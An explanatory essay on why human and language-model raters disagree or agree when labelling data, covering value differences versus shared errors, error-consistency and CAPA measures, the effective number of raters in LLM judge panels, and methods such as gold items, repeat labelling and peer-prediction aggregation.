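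Strictness still affects both measures, though. If the top nine transcripts in the earlier example are truly unsafe, the rater who flags nine scores 1 on both measures and the rater who flags three scores 0.33 on both, even though they rank the transcripts identically. The paper cautions that its measures can't explain why groups differ, and it recommends qualitative research alongside them.

### Tolerance of harm or a habit of scoring

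Strictness is a value if it comes from how a rater weighs missed harms against false alarms. Somebody who thinks a reply is harmful with probability p should flag it if

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A rater who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag any transcript with a probability above 0.1. One who considers them equally bad should flag only those above 0.5. The two could agree about every probability and still flag very different numbers of transcripts. In that case, the correct labels are different for each rater, and averaging their labels would impose a compromise on a question of policy.

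A rater's strictness is just a habit if they would have been equally happy to choose another number. For example, some people avoid the ends of any scale, and "moderately harmful" may mean something milder to one person than to another. Correcting for such habits loses nothing the rater cares about. However, the same correction would erase real differences in how much harm raters tolerate, so *VetScore*'s adjustment suits a project that wants to know how harmful claims are, but not one that needs to decide how much harm to allow.

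Definitions and examples should reduce differences that come from reading the scale differently. Half of the D3 raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive". The F statistic for differences between regions, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it, so the definition seems to have narrowed the differences only a little. But it described only the top grade, so raters could still have read the lower grades differently.

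Changing the consequences of a flag would be more informative. If a flag adds a warning to a reply instead of blocking it, false alarms matter less, so a rater who weighs consequences should flag more, while a rater with a fixed habit wouldn't change. Another test is to have raters compare two replies. Asking which is more harmful removes most effects of strictness, whatever their source. Asking whether a useful but slightly risky reply is better than a refusal measures tolerance for risk without relying on a rating scale.

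### From a stable bloc to different values

Researchers may be tempted to conclude that a bloc holds different values because the same people keep siding with one another. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises:

1. The same raters side together on new items.
2. The split comes from the raters and not from the items they happened to receive.
3. It is more than a habit of using the scale.
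4. The raters understand the items and the question alike.
5. Raters who meet these conditions and still disagree must hold different values.

Stability directly supports only the first premise. Suppose values, scoring habits and unequal knowledge are equally likely explanations for a split, and the split would recur 90% of the time if values caused it, 90% if habits did and 80% if unequal knowledge did. Seeing the split recur would raise the probability that values caused it from 33% to 35%.

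The way a project assigns items can create a stable split that has little to do with the raters. In the sexism data, someone who received an unusually sexist set of tweets would look strict in both halves of that set. Comparing people on the same items avoids this problem but can't rule out habits, because a person who avoids high scores this week will probably avoid them next week.

Knowledge can be just as stable. If A, B and C don't know which doses are dangerous, they will keep passing transcripts about doses until somebody tells them. Schwartz's definition makes the fourth premise even harder to establish, because values also shape how people interpret information. Someone who cares deeply about loyalty might hear contempt in a joke about their country where others hear affection. The raters' labels would then differ because of their values, even though they also understood the joke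 differently.

Raters who read every transcript the same way might still disagree about the consequences. D, E and F may think people act on a chatbot's medical advice, while A, B and C think almost everyone checks with a pharmacist. Both groups could care equally about preventing overdoses. Raters may also apply a rule they learned from an employer without endorsing it, as sleep specialists from different institutions might.

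Instability in the blocs isn't good evidence against different values either. Without the three transcripts about doses, clustering no longer reliably finds the invented blocs. Even if A, B and C value adults' freedom to get advice about doses, their ratings of a new batch of transcripts without medical questions wouldn't show it.

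## Blocs that reflect shared errors

Raters can also agree because they share an error, meaning that they give the same label and it is wrong by a standard that they accept or that the project requires. In the label table, a shared error looks the same as a shared opinion.

### When a label counts as wrong

A project's written rules are the plainest standard for judging whether a label is wrong. If dangerous advice on doses counts as unsafe under those rules, a rater who passes transcript 7 has made an error, even if they disagree with the rule. A label can also be factually wrong. For example, a rater may call a reply accurate when it recommends twice the safe dose, which anyone can check in a reference book. Where there are no rules or facts to check, a label can still be wrong by the rater's own judgment, if they would change it after a slower reading.

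A subjective task therefore usually has some standard, though that standard may determine few of the labels. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant, so they could make few errors apart from slips and misread passages. If A reads transcript 7 carefully, knows what the dose would do and still passes it, while D still flags it, neither has made an error.

The standards for judging a label wrong can conflict. A rater who ignores a rule because they think it is foolish gives labels that are wrong under the rule but right in their own view. Treating those labels as mistakes would mistake a disagreement about values for a training problem, so a study of shared errors needs to state which standard it uses. The majority's label is a poor standard for finding blocs because it makes every minority wrong by definition.

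### How raters come to share mistakes

To be wrong together more often than chance, raters need something that pushes them in the same direction.

Raters can form a bloc because they misread an instruction in the same way. If the question is whether the model's reply was harmful, but some raters judge the user's request instead, they will all flag conversations in which the model refused a harmful request. Examples in the instructions can also mislead raters. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the examples given to workers for 14 crowdsourced datasets and found that, on average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples repeated a single word pattern. The paper is about patterns that carry over into the data workers produce, so it identifies a common source of bias but doesn't show how many labels are wrong because of it.

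Raters may also prefer the same answers for the wrong reason. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used generated answers that varied in how assertive they sounded. Assertiveness distorted people's judgments about which answers contained errors, and people preferred the more assertive answers. Raters can like a confident tone as a matter of taste, but they make an error when they judge a claim correct because of it. Similarly, a rater may choose a longer answer because they want detail or because they mistake detail for accuracy.

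Annotators can make the same errors because their interface hides context they need. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), crowdworkers labelled online comments as hate, counter-hate (a challenge to someone else's hate) or neutral, with and without seeing the preceding comment. Of the comments they labelled counter-hate when they could see the preceding one, 26.2% were labelled counter-hate without it, 55.1% neutral and 18.7% hate. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since even neutral comments changed label 17.8% of the time. Still, a team that couldn't see the preceding comment would misjudge many of the same items and look like a bloc beside a team that could.

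Randomly assigning annotators to task layouts can separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the annotators. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) did this with five layouts for the same tweets. If annotators agree more with people who had the same layout than with people who had a different one, the layout is probably responsible.

Raters who train in the same batch see the same worked examples, which can lead them to make the same errors. A language model's prompt can have a similar effect. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for questions that one model gets right or wrong together. There was no detectable pattern when the model's answers were independent draws, but one appeared when all the questions in a pass over the test shared a random seed or the same few worked examples. Each pass then resembles a rater with lasting habits, although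 the model never changes.

Copying is the simplest cause. Suppose one rater copies another's label with probability p and otherwise labels at random, using each label as often as the other rater does. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the kappa between them is then p. A and B in the invented table have a kappa of 0.67, the value expected if B copied two-thirds of A's labels and tossed a coin for the rest. By the product rule, two raters who don't copy, each with a competence of 0.82, would also have a kappa of 0.67, so kappa alone can't distinguish copying from knowledge.

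Sharing an AI tool has the same effect as copying from a common source. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators matched a language model's topic labels 43.9% of the time on average when working alone, and 71.5% of the time when they saw the model's suggestions. If these figures are shares of labels, two annotators who each match the model 71.5% of the time must both match it, and therefore agree with each other, on at least 43% of items. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers also anchored on a model's suggestions. It leaves open whether people with specialist knowledge would do so less, though the experts in *The LLM Effect* evidently anchored too.

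### Error consistency

To measure whether raters make the same mistakes, a researcher needs the right answers for at least a sample of items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, record each response as right or wrong and calculate Cohen's kappa on these records. They call the result error consistency. The observed overlap is the share of items on which both raters are right or both are wrong. The overlap expected from independent errors follows from Cohen's formula, with each rater's accuracy in place of their flagging rate. For two raters who are each 80% accurate, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Here they label 100 transcripts:

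| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Only the first rater right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the second rater right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Observed overlap | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

With only two labels, raters choose the same label exactly when they are both right or both wrong, so the observed overlap equals their raw agreement. The chance correction, however, differs from the one in ordinary kappa. Suppose the written rules make transcripts 1 to 9 in the invented table unsafe and the other three safe. Then A missed 7, 8 and 9, and D missed 4, 5 and 6. Each is right on nine of the twelve, so chance predicts an overlap of 0.625, but the actual overlap is 0.5. Their error consistency is therefore −0.33, although their ordinary kappa is 0. A and B, who both miss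 all three transcripts about doses, have an error consistency of 0.64.

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. In three experiments with altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three experiments. The networks therefore formed something like a bloc of their own, even though their designs varied.

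Klein and colleagues reanalysed results of this kind and found that the gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between individual models weren't statistically significant. Even with 400 items, a confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. Error consistency is also hard to interpret when raters differ in accuracy. If one rater is 95% accurate and another is 60% accurate, their error consistency can't exceed 0.15, even if the less accurate rater repeats all of the other's mistakes. If neither rater makes any mistakes, the measure is undefined.

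### CAPA

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each rater gave. This matters when there are more than two labels, but not when the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose two raters label each of 100 replies as an insult, a medical risk, a privacy breach or harmless. Both get 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Their error consistency is 1, even if they never choose the same wrong label for a reply.

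Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repair this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa, but two raters now match on an item only if they give the same answer. If the raters' accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and there are L possible answers, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (L − 1)

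The second term is the chance that both raters happen to pick the same wrong answer. In the example, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653.

| Answers on the 20 replies both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong category | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong categories chosen at random | 0.87 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Never the same wrong category | 0.80 | 1 | 0.42 |

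CAPA remains above zero in the last row because it counts failing on the same replies as a similarity. The formula assumes that independent raters would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, so a wrong answer that everyone is prone to choose raises CAPA, as it should when the aim is to find shared errors.

CAPA can also use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each answer. Observed agreement is then the chance that two models would match if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. If one model splits two options 49–51 and another splits them 51–49, their top answers differ, but their probabilities are almost identical. Their observed agreement is 0.50, whereas comparing only their top answers would give 0.

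### Language models as judges

Many projects now use language models as raters. Goel and colleagues tested whether these judges favour models that share their mistakes. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

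Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it was still significant for all nine. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because it is hard to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it less capable.

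One likely mechanism is that a judge that shares a mistaken belief with the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overrate weaker models for this reason. They also underrate stronger ones, because a judge that is wrong about a question will reject the right answer.

Models often give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that on a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even after allowing for a shared developer. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models when they compared only models from different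 developers. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this trend, since good models that all answer a question correctly will seem to share an error if the key is wrong.

Similarity also matters when one model labels training data for another. Goel and colleagues had small models label data for larger ones on 15 tasks. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two models made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and improvement was −0.85, and −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

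### The effective number of raters

Shared errors reduce how much a vote adds to the judgment of one rater. Suppose N raters are each right with probability p, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. (For equally accurate raters, ρ is the same as error consistency.) *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of raters who are right on an item:

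Var = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

When errors are independent, the variance shrinks towards zero as more raters join. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters who would produce the same variance:

n_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five raters with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent raters. Adding more raters of the same kind cannot raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

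The effective number describes variance, and it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. That depends on who shares errors with whom. In this table each of the five raters is 80% accurate:

| How the errors arise | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 5.0 | 94% |
| All five are right or wrong together on a random half of the items | 0.5 | 1.7 | 87% |
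| Three are always right or wrong together, and the other two are independent | 0.3 | 2.3 | 80% |

The last pool has a lower average correlation than the one above it, but its majority vote is less accurate. The three raters who err together form a majority on every item, so the other two never affect the result.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence when raters share errors. If the five raters err independently, a unanimous label is wrong about one time in 1,000. If they are all right or all wrong together on half the items and err independently on the rest, it is wrong 15% of the time. Similarly, the odds that five novices who agree are correct would drop from 22:1 to 1.9:1 if four of them had copied the fifth.

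A larger crowd doesn't remove the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the majority vote's error rate for an unlimited number of equally accurate models whose answers depend partly on a common hidden factor. If each model is 80% accurate and the correlation between their hidden scores is 0.5, the majority would still be wrong about 12% of the time, and at a correlation of 1 it would be no more accurate than a single model.

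If transcripts 1 to 9 in the invented table are unsafe, a project that employed only A, B and C would get eight unanimous verdicts, and the three on transcripts about doses would be wrong. Adding D, E and F reveals the disagreement, but a strict majority vote among all the raters gets only six transcripts right, fewer than any rater alone. Counting ties as unsafe raises this to ten.

### Panels of AI judges

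Studies from 2026 have measured the effective number for panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges had an effective number of 2.18. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

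All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51 they gave the same wrong label, so 9.1% of their 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between judges to 0.46. Using models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that errors are independent, scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

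The standard in this experiment is weak, because the "right" label is whatever most of 100 people chose. On an ambiguous sentence, nine models that agree on a less popular reading may not be mistaken. But ambiguity can't explain all of the models' agreement. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of preference comparisons with fixed answers.

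Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten people. Kohli drew labels at random from each item's totals, so the estimate describes a mixed crowd. A panel recruited from a single bloc could have a much lower effective number.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each, which had an error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench. Their error correlation was 0.56 and their effective number was 1.4, yet their majority vote was correct on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 60.3% for the ten small judges on the same pairs. A panel of good judges with shared errors can therefore be far more accurate than a more independent panel of poor ones.

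The strong judges were less accurate on 300 comparisons from a safety dataset. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, because two wrong judges often outvoted a right one. Adding three Gemini models and five small open ones raised the majority's accuracy to 71.3%. On RewardBench, the same additions lowered it from 93.3% to 91.5%. The reference labels in the safety data are also judgments, so some of the "errors" may reflect different standards.

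Hossain and colleagues also show that an average can hide a bloc. They reversed the reference labels on comparisons where judges who tended to favour an answer for its position already supported the other answer. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered the measured correlation from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the implied effective number from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent, but only 79% of its strong majorities were correct. In the original data, removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majorities on RewardBench. That count leaves out any majorities that the removal made wrong, so it doesn't show that removing the cluster is a good policy.

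Shared errors also make comparisons between AI systems look too certain. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that treated every judge's vote as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time. Treating each comparison as one observation reduced that rate to 52%.

In the most recent example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answer. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

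### Shared errors without an answer key

Agreement can sometimes establish a minimum accuracy without an answer key, but shared errors undermine the argument. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that a model is at least as accurate as its rate of agreement with a reference rater. The proof assumes that when the rater is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. A and B violate this assumption if transcripts 1 to 9 are unsafe. They agree on 83% of the transcripts, but B is right on only 58%, because B repeats all of A's mistakes.

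A pool's own labels can, in principle, show that its raters' errors aren't independent. Three raters choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of votes on an item. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the raters' errors are independent, the counts of these patterns determine the share of unsafe items and each rater's accuracy, apart from a second solution with the two labels swapped throughout. The true share in a finite set must be a ratio of whole numbers, so if the share calculated from the counts contains a square root that doesn't simplify, the errors weren't independent.

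Almost any real trio would fail this test, because even a slight correlation between errors causes failure. Failing therefore doesn't show that the shared errors are large enough to matter. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest solving the equations for every trio among four raters and checking whether the answers match. They conjecture that matching answers imply independent errors, but they haven't proved it for raters who choose between two labels.

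## Telling values, errors and expertise apart

Shared values, a shared error and shared knowledge can each produce the invented table exactly as it stands. D, E and F flag the advice on doses in transcripts 7 to 9 and pass the insults in 4 to 6, and three stories explain this equally well:

- In the values story, all six raters know that the doses are dangerous and understand the insults. D, E and F care less about insults and more about risky advice.
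- In the misreading story, the rules tell raters to flag insults and to pass professional advice, which another team reviews. D, E and F misread the rule about professional advice and think it is the thing they should be looking for, so they flag the doses and leave the insults alone.
- In the pharmacist story, the rules cover both insults and dangerous advice. D, E and F are pharmacists who see that the doses are dangerous, and A, B and C don't. The insults are in slang that A, B and C know and the pharmacists don't.

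### Why labels can't settle the cause

Suppose that in every story D, E and F each have a 95% chance of flagging a transcript about doses and a 5% chance of flagging an insult, with the reverse for A, B and C. If the chances for the other transcripts are also the same, the invented table is equally probable in all three stories. By Bayes' rule,

P(values | table) / P(misreading | table) = [P(values) / P(misreading)] × [P(table | values) / P(table | misreading)]

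The last ratio is 1, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the labels should still think so afterwards. Kappa, alpha, the clusters and the eigenvalue test all come from the same labels, so they can't distinguish the two explanations either, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't change that.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that annotators who consistently accept each other's reasoning may share a valid interpretation, but may also share a shortcut or have learned from the same guidelines. Specialists and novices could also fall into separate groups.

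Votes can't always settle which bloc is right, either. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, cite their earlier proof that even if everyone reasons perfectly, votes and stated confidence aren't enough to identify the right answer when the most common evidence may be misleading.

### What the pattern of agreement does show

The labels contain some information about the causes of disagreement, because they can separate random variation from systematic disagreement. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) attributes this distinction to Krippendorff.

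Suppose we add a fourth explanation, that D, E and F are guessing, and give all four a starting probability of 25%. Three guessers would agree as strongly as D, E and F do only 0.45% of the time. If each of the other explanations would produce agreement that strong half the time, the probability of guessing falls to 0.3% and each of the others rises to about 33%. The labels therefore make guessing very unlikely but don't help us choose among the other three explanations.

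The labels can also show how much of a disagreement comes from differences in strictness. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for two returning annotators. The new annotator's AC1 with them was 0.08 and 0.11, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 54% and 55%. Given the different flagging rates, raw agreement couldn't have exceeded 63% and 58%, so at least four-fifths of the disagreements were unavoidable. The new annotator seems to have flagged much of what the others flagged and a lot more. This could be because the annotator had less tolerance for stigma, read the definition too broadly, or noticed subtle stigma that the others missed.

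In the invented example, knowing that the annotators split over insults and doses makes some explanations more plausible, but that information comes from reading the transcripts. To narrow down the explanations further, a researcher needs a test for which they imply different results.

### Gold items

A gold item has a label established independently of the raters being studied. To test whether raters misread a rule, the person who wrote the rules can label a few new transcripts that need no special knowledge, such as one with sound advice about a rental contract. D, E and F would flag that transcript if they had misread the rule, but pass it under the other explanations. A reference book can supply the labels for items that test medical knowledge. Some of these items should include doses that look high but are correct, because pharmacists would pass them and someone who flagged every mention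 of medicine wouldn't.

Ten items can be enough to tell a strong rater from a weak one. A rater who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance of getting at least nine of ten right, compared with a 9% chance for a rater who is right 65% of the time.

Many projects use gold items only to check attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs were identical. A rater who gets an identical pair wrong probably isn't reading, but getting it right is little evidence of good judgement on harder pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues note that contradictory ratings persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. To test judgement, gold items therefore need to be about as hard as the disputed ones.

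Gold labels can also reflect somebody's values. A project leader who dislikes insults might mark transcript 4 "unsafe" even though no rule covers it. If D, E and F differ from the other raters in values, they will fail that item and look incompetent. Error consistency will show whether several raters miss the same gold items, but not whether they misread a rule or lacked knowledge, so rules and facts need separate gold items.

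### Repeat labelling

A researcher can have a rater label the same items again after a few weeks. Krippendorff calls agreement between the two rounds stability. According to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), he distinguishes it from reproducibility (agreement between raters) and accuracy (agreement with a standard).

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even though the researchers had reversed the order of the two responses. Alpha between raters was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This suggests that people had fairly steady but different ideas of what "similar meaning" involves. But the two measures aren't directly comparable, because raters choosing at random would land within one point of their earlier score 52% of the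 time.

Other tasks produce less stable labels. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran start from the observation that human judgements are rarely consistent over time, and study this in hate speech labelling. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. One reader is little evidence about readers in general, but the result is a reason to test consistency by repeating the judgement that defines a bloc rather than an easier part of the task.

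Disagreement sometimes disappears when annotators score the same texts again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators whose first scores were nearly unrelated rescored 250 texts. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own old ones. This could happen if both had been careless at first or had come to read the scale in the same way, whereas settled differences in values should persist.

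Repeat labelling can't show which of the three explanations for D, E and F is right, because all of them imply stable labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for finding people who consistently misread a question, such as interviews about how they understood it. When raters repeat a task, they may also remember and reuse their first answers, which makes them look too stable, or get tired and relax their standards, which makes them look unstable.

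### Checking explanations

Raters can also judge whether their own labels were mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They could give each of 500 items several labels, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it.

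The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it. They found 129 errors among the 878 labels (14.7%), counting each label once per item. Removing these errors lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so some of the variation remained. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only explanations that their own writers accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted.

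The increase to 0.69 is partly circular, because people tend to reject labels they disagree with. If each of the two invented blocs rejected the other's reasons, peer judgement would remove every label that separates them. For example, E and F would support D's flag on transcript 7, but A, B and C would reject it, so it would fail by three votes to two. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that only peers had rejected 92 of the 153 rejected explanations for "neither" labels. Those peers may have spotted mistakes that the writers missed, or they may have overruled valid readings.

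When annotators later reject their own label, that isn't conclusive evidence of an error either. In one item, annotators judged whether preprints "can cost as much as $5", given that the price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents". One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later rejected that label, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

People also differ in how readily they reject their own work. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the odds of an annotator doing this differed by a factor of about 3.3 between annotators one standard deviation apart, but hardly varied between items. The differences between annotators might reflect how many mistakes they made or how willing they were to admit them.

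Chew and colleagues also modelled who accepted whose explanations. The variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges, 0.02 between writers and 0.23 between particular pairings of writer and judge. They conclude that the annotators had partly different standards of truth. But by their own criterion, the variances for writers and pairings should be much larger than the variance for items, and both are smaller. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own explanations, so favouring one's own explanations could account for some of the pairing effect.

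Reading annotators' explanations still seems to help find errors that counting votes misses. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how likely they were to be errors, using several methods. Of the 100 most suspect labels, 47 were errors when the ranking used peers' judgements of the explanations, and 46 when GPT-4 read the explanations. The figure was 42 when the ranking used how many of the four annotators had chosen each label, and 35 when it used the votes of 100 crowdworkers. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to both write and validate explanations, so a misconception could affect both steps.

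It would help to ask the invented raters whether each explanation they read makes sense and whether they would now give the label it supports. In the values story, A can accept that someone might take a fatal dose, but A can still think the chatbot should answer. In the pharmacist story, A would change the label if A found the explanation convincing.

### Discussion between raters

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) found in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* that discussion can make crowdworkers' answers more accurate and reveal why they disagreed. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers independently described 32 records of AI agents working on software. The team then reviewed 110 differences and changed 17 of the main reviewer's labels. Many differences were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown", which suggests that the boundary between these categories was unclear.

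*ClimateCause* (2026) followed a set order when two annotators marked different causal relations in climate reports. The researchers first corrected violations of the guidelines, then added relations that an annotator had missed because an abbreviation implied them. The remaining disputes went to a third annotator and were settled by majority vote. The researchers presumed that annotators missed the abbreviated relations because they lacked knowledge. They could have tested this by explaining the abbreviations and asking the annotators to try again.

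Discussion is less dependable on moral questions. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2019) describes group polarization, the widespread tendency of groups to become more extreme, and notes that discussion only sometimes produces consensus. Raters may also give in to a confident colleague or to the majority.

To limit this, the researcher can have raters relabel privately after the discussion, write down what changed their minds, and label new transcripts a week later. If A now flags a dose because a pharmacist pointed out that it is four times the daily limit, and later flags a similar dose without help, A has learned something. If A flags only the transcript they discussed, A may just have given in.

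### Rewritten instructions

If a bloc exists because its raters misread a rule, clearer wording should make it disappear. A researcher can test this by giving the new wording to a random half of each bloc and the old wording to everyone else, then comparing their labels on new transcripts. The raters with the old wording show how much the labels would have changed without the new wording.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried a related approach on ratings of word similarity and of toxic comments. They measured each rater's uncertainty about an item separately from the disagreement between raters. For items with a lot of disagreement, they had a group discuss the problem and write new guidelines, and for items where individuals were unsure, they added context.

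The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity among the most disputed tenth of items. Some of this reduction may be regression to the mean, since items chosen for extreme disagreement tend to show less of it when rated again. Most of the disagreement about toxicity remained, possibly because the guidelines were not clear enough or because the raters disagreed about more than the wording.

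Adding context reduced uncertainty by 21.4% and 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth of items. But adding it to every item increased disagreement by 2.06% for word similarity and 3.54% for toxicity. Perhaps people who understood a comment better became surer of opposing judgements. In a simulation, matching the remedy to each item reduced both averages, although the improvement wasn't statistically significant once Chen and Zhang included the items that needed no remedy.

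A rewritten rule can also hide a difference in values. If the new instructions say "flag every insult", D, E and F will probably comply even if they originally disagreed because of their values, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that they had misread the old instructions. The new wording should clarify the question without settling the dispute. It helps to ask raters to restate the original rule in their own words, because someone who restates it correctly and then changes their label was probably complying with the new rule, not correcting a misreading.

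### Predictions of other raters' answers

If most raters lack some piece of knowledge, the majority will be wrong, but those who have it may expect to be outvoted. McCoy and Prelec use this expectation to find right answers that only a minority gives. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. For a question with two answers, the simple version of the method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

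Their illustrative numbers can be applied to a dose that is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. In that case, 80% of raters would see nothing wrong with a harmless dose, and 70% would see nothing wrong with a dangerous one. A rater who sees nothing wrong should put the probability that the dose is harmless at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.53, and vote "safe". A rater who sees a problem should put that probability at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.40, and vote "unsafe".

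If the dose is dangerous, 70% of raters vote "safe" and the majority is wrong. Those who vote "safe" expect 75.3% of raters to do so, and those who vote "unsafe" expect 74.0%, so the average prediction is 74.9%. "Unsafe" gets 30% of the votes when raters expected about 25%, so the method correctly chooses it.

McCoy and Prelec turned this idea into a statistical model that also estimates expertise. They report that it performed well against other models, including a version of cultural consensus theory, on data from seven studies. The tasks included estimating art prices and diagnosing skin lesions, which have right answers.

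The method also returns an answer when there isn't a right one. McCoy and Prelec describe a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said yes. Those who agreed predicted that 61% of others would, and those who refused predicted 30%. "Yes" is surprisingly popular because the actual share is higher than the average prediction of about 45.5%, although the question was about personal willingness. The method could mark D, E and F as right about insults in the same way.

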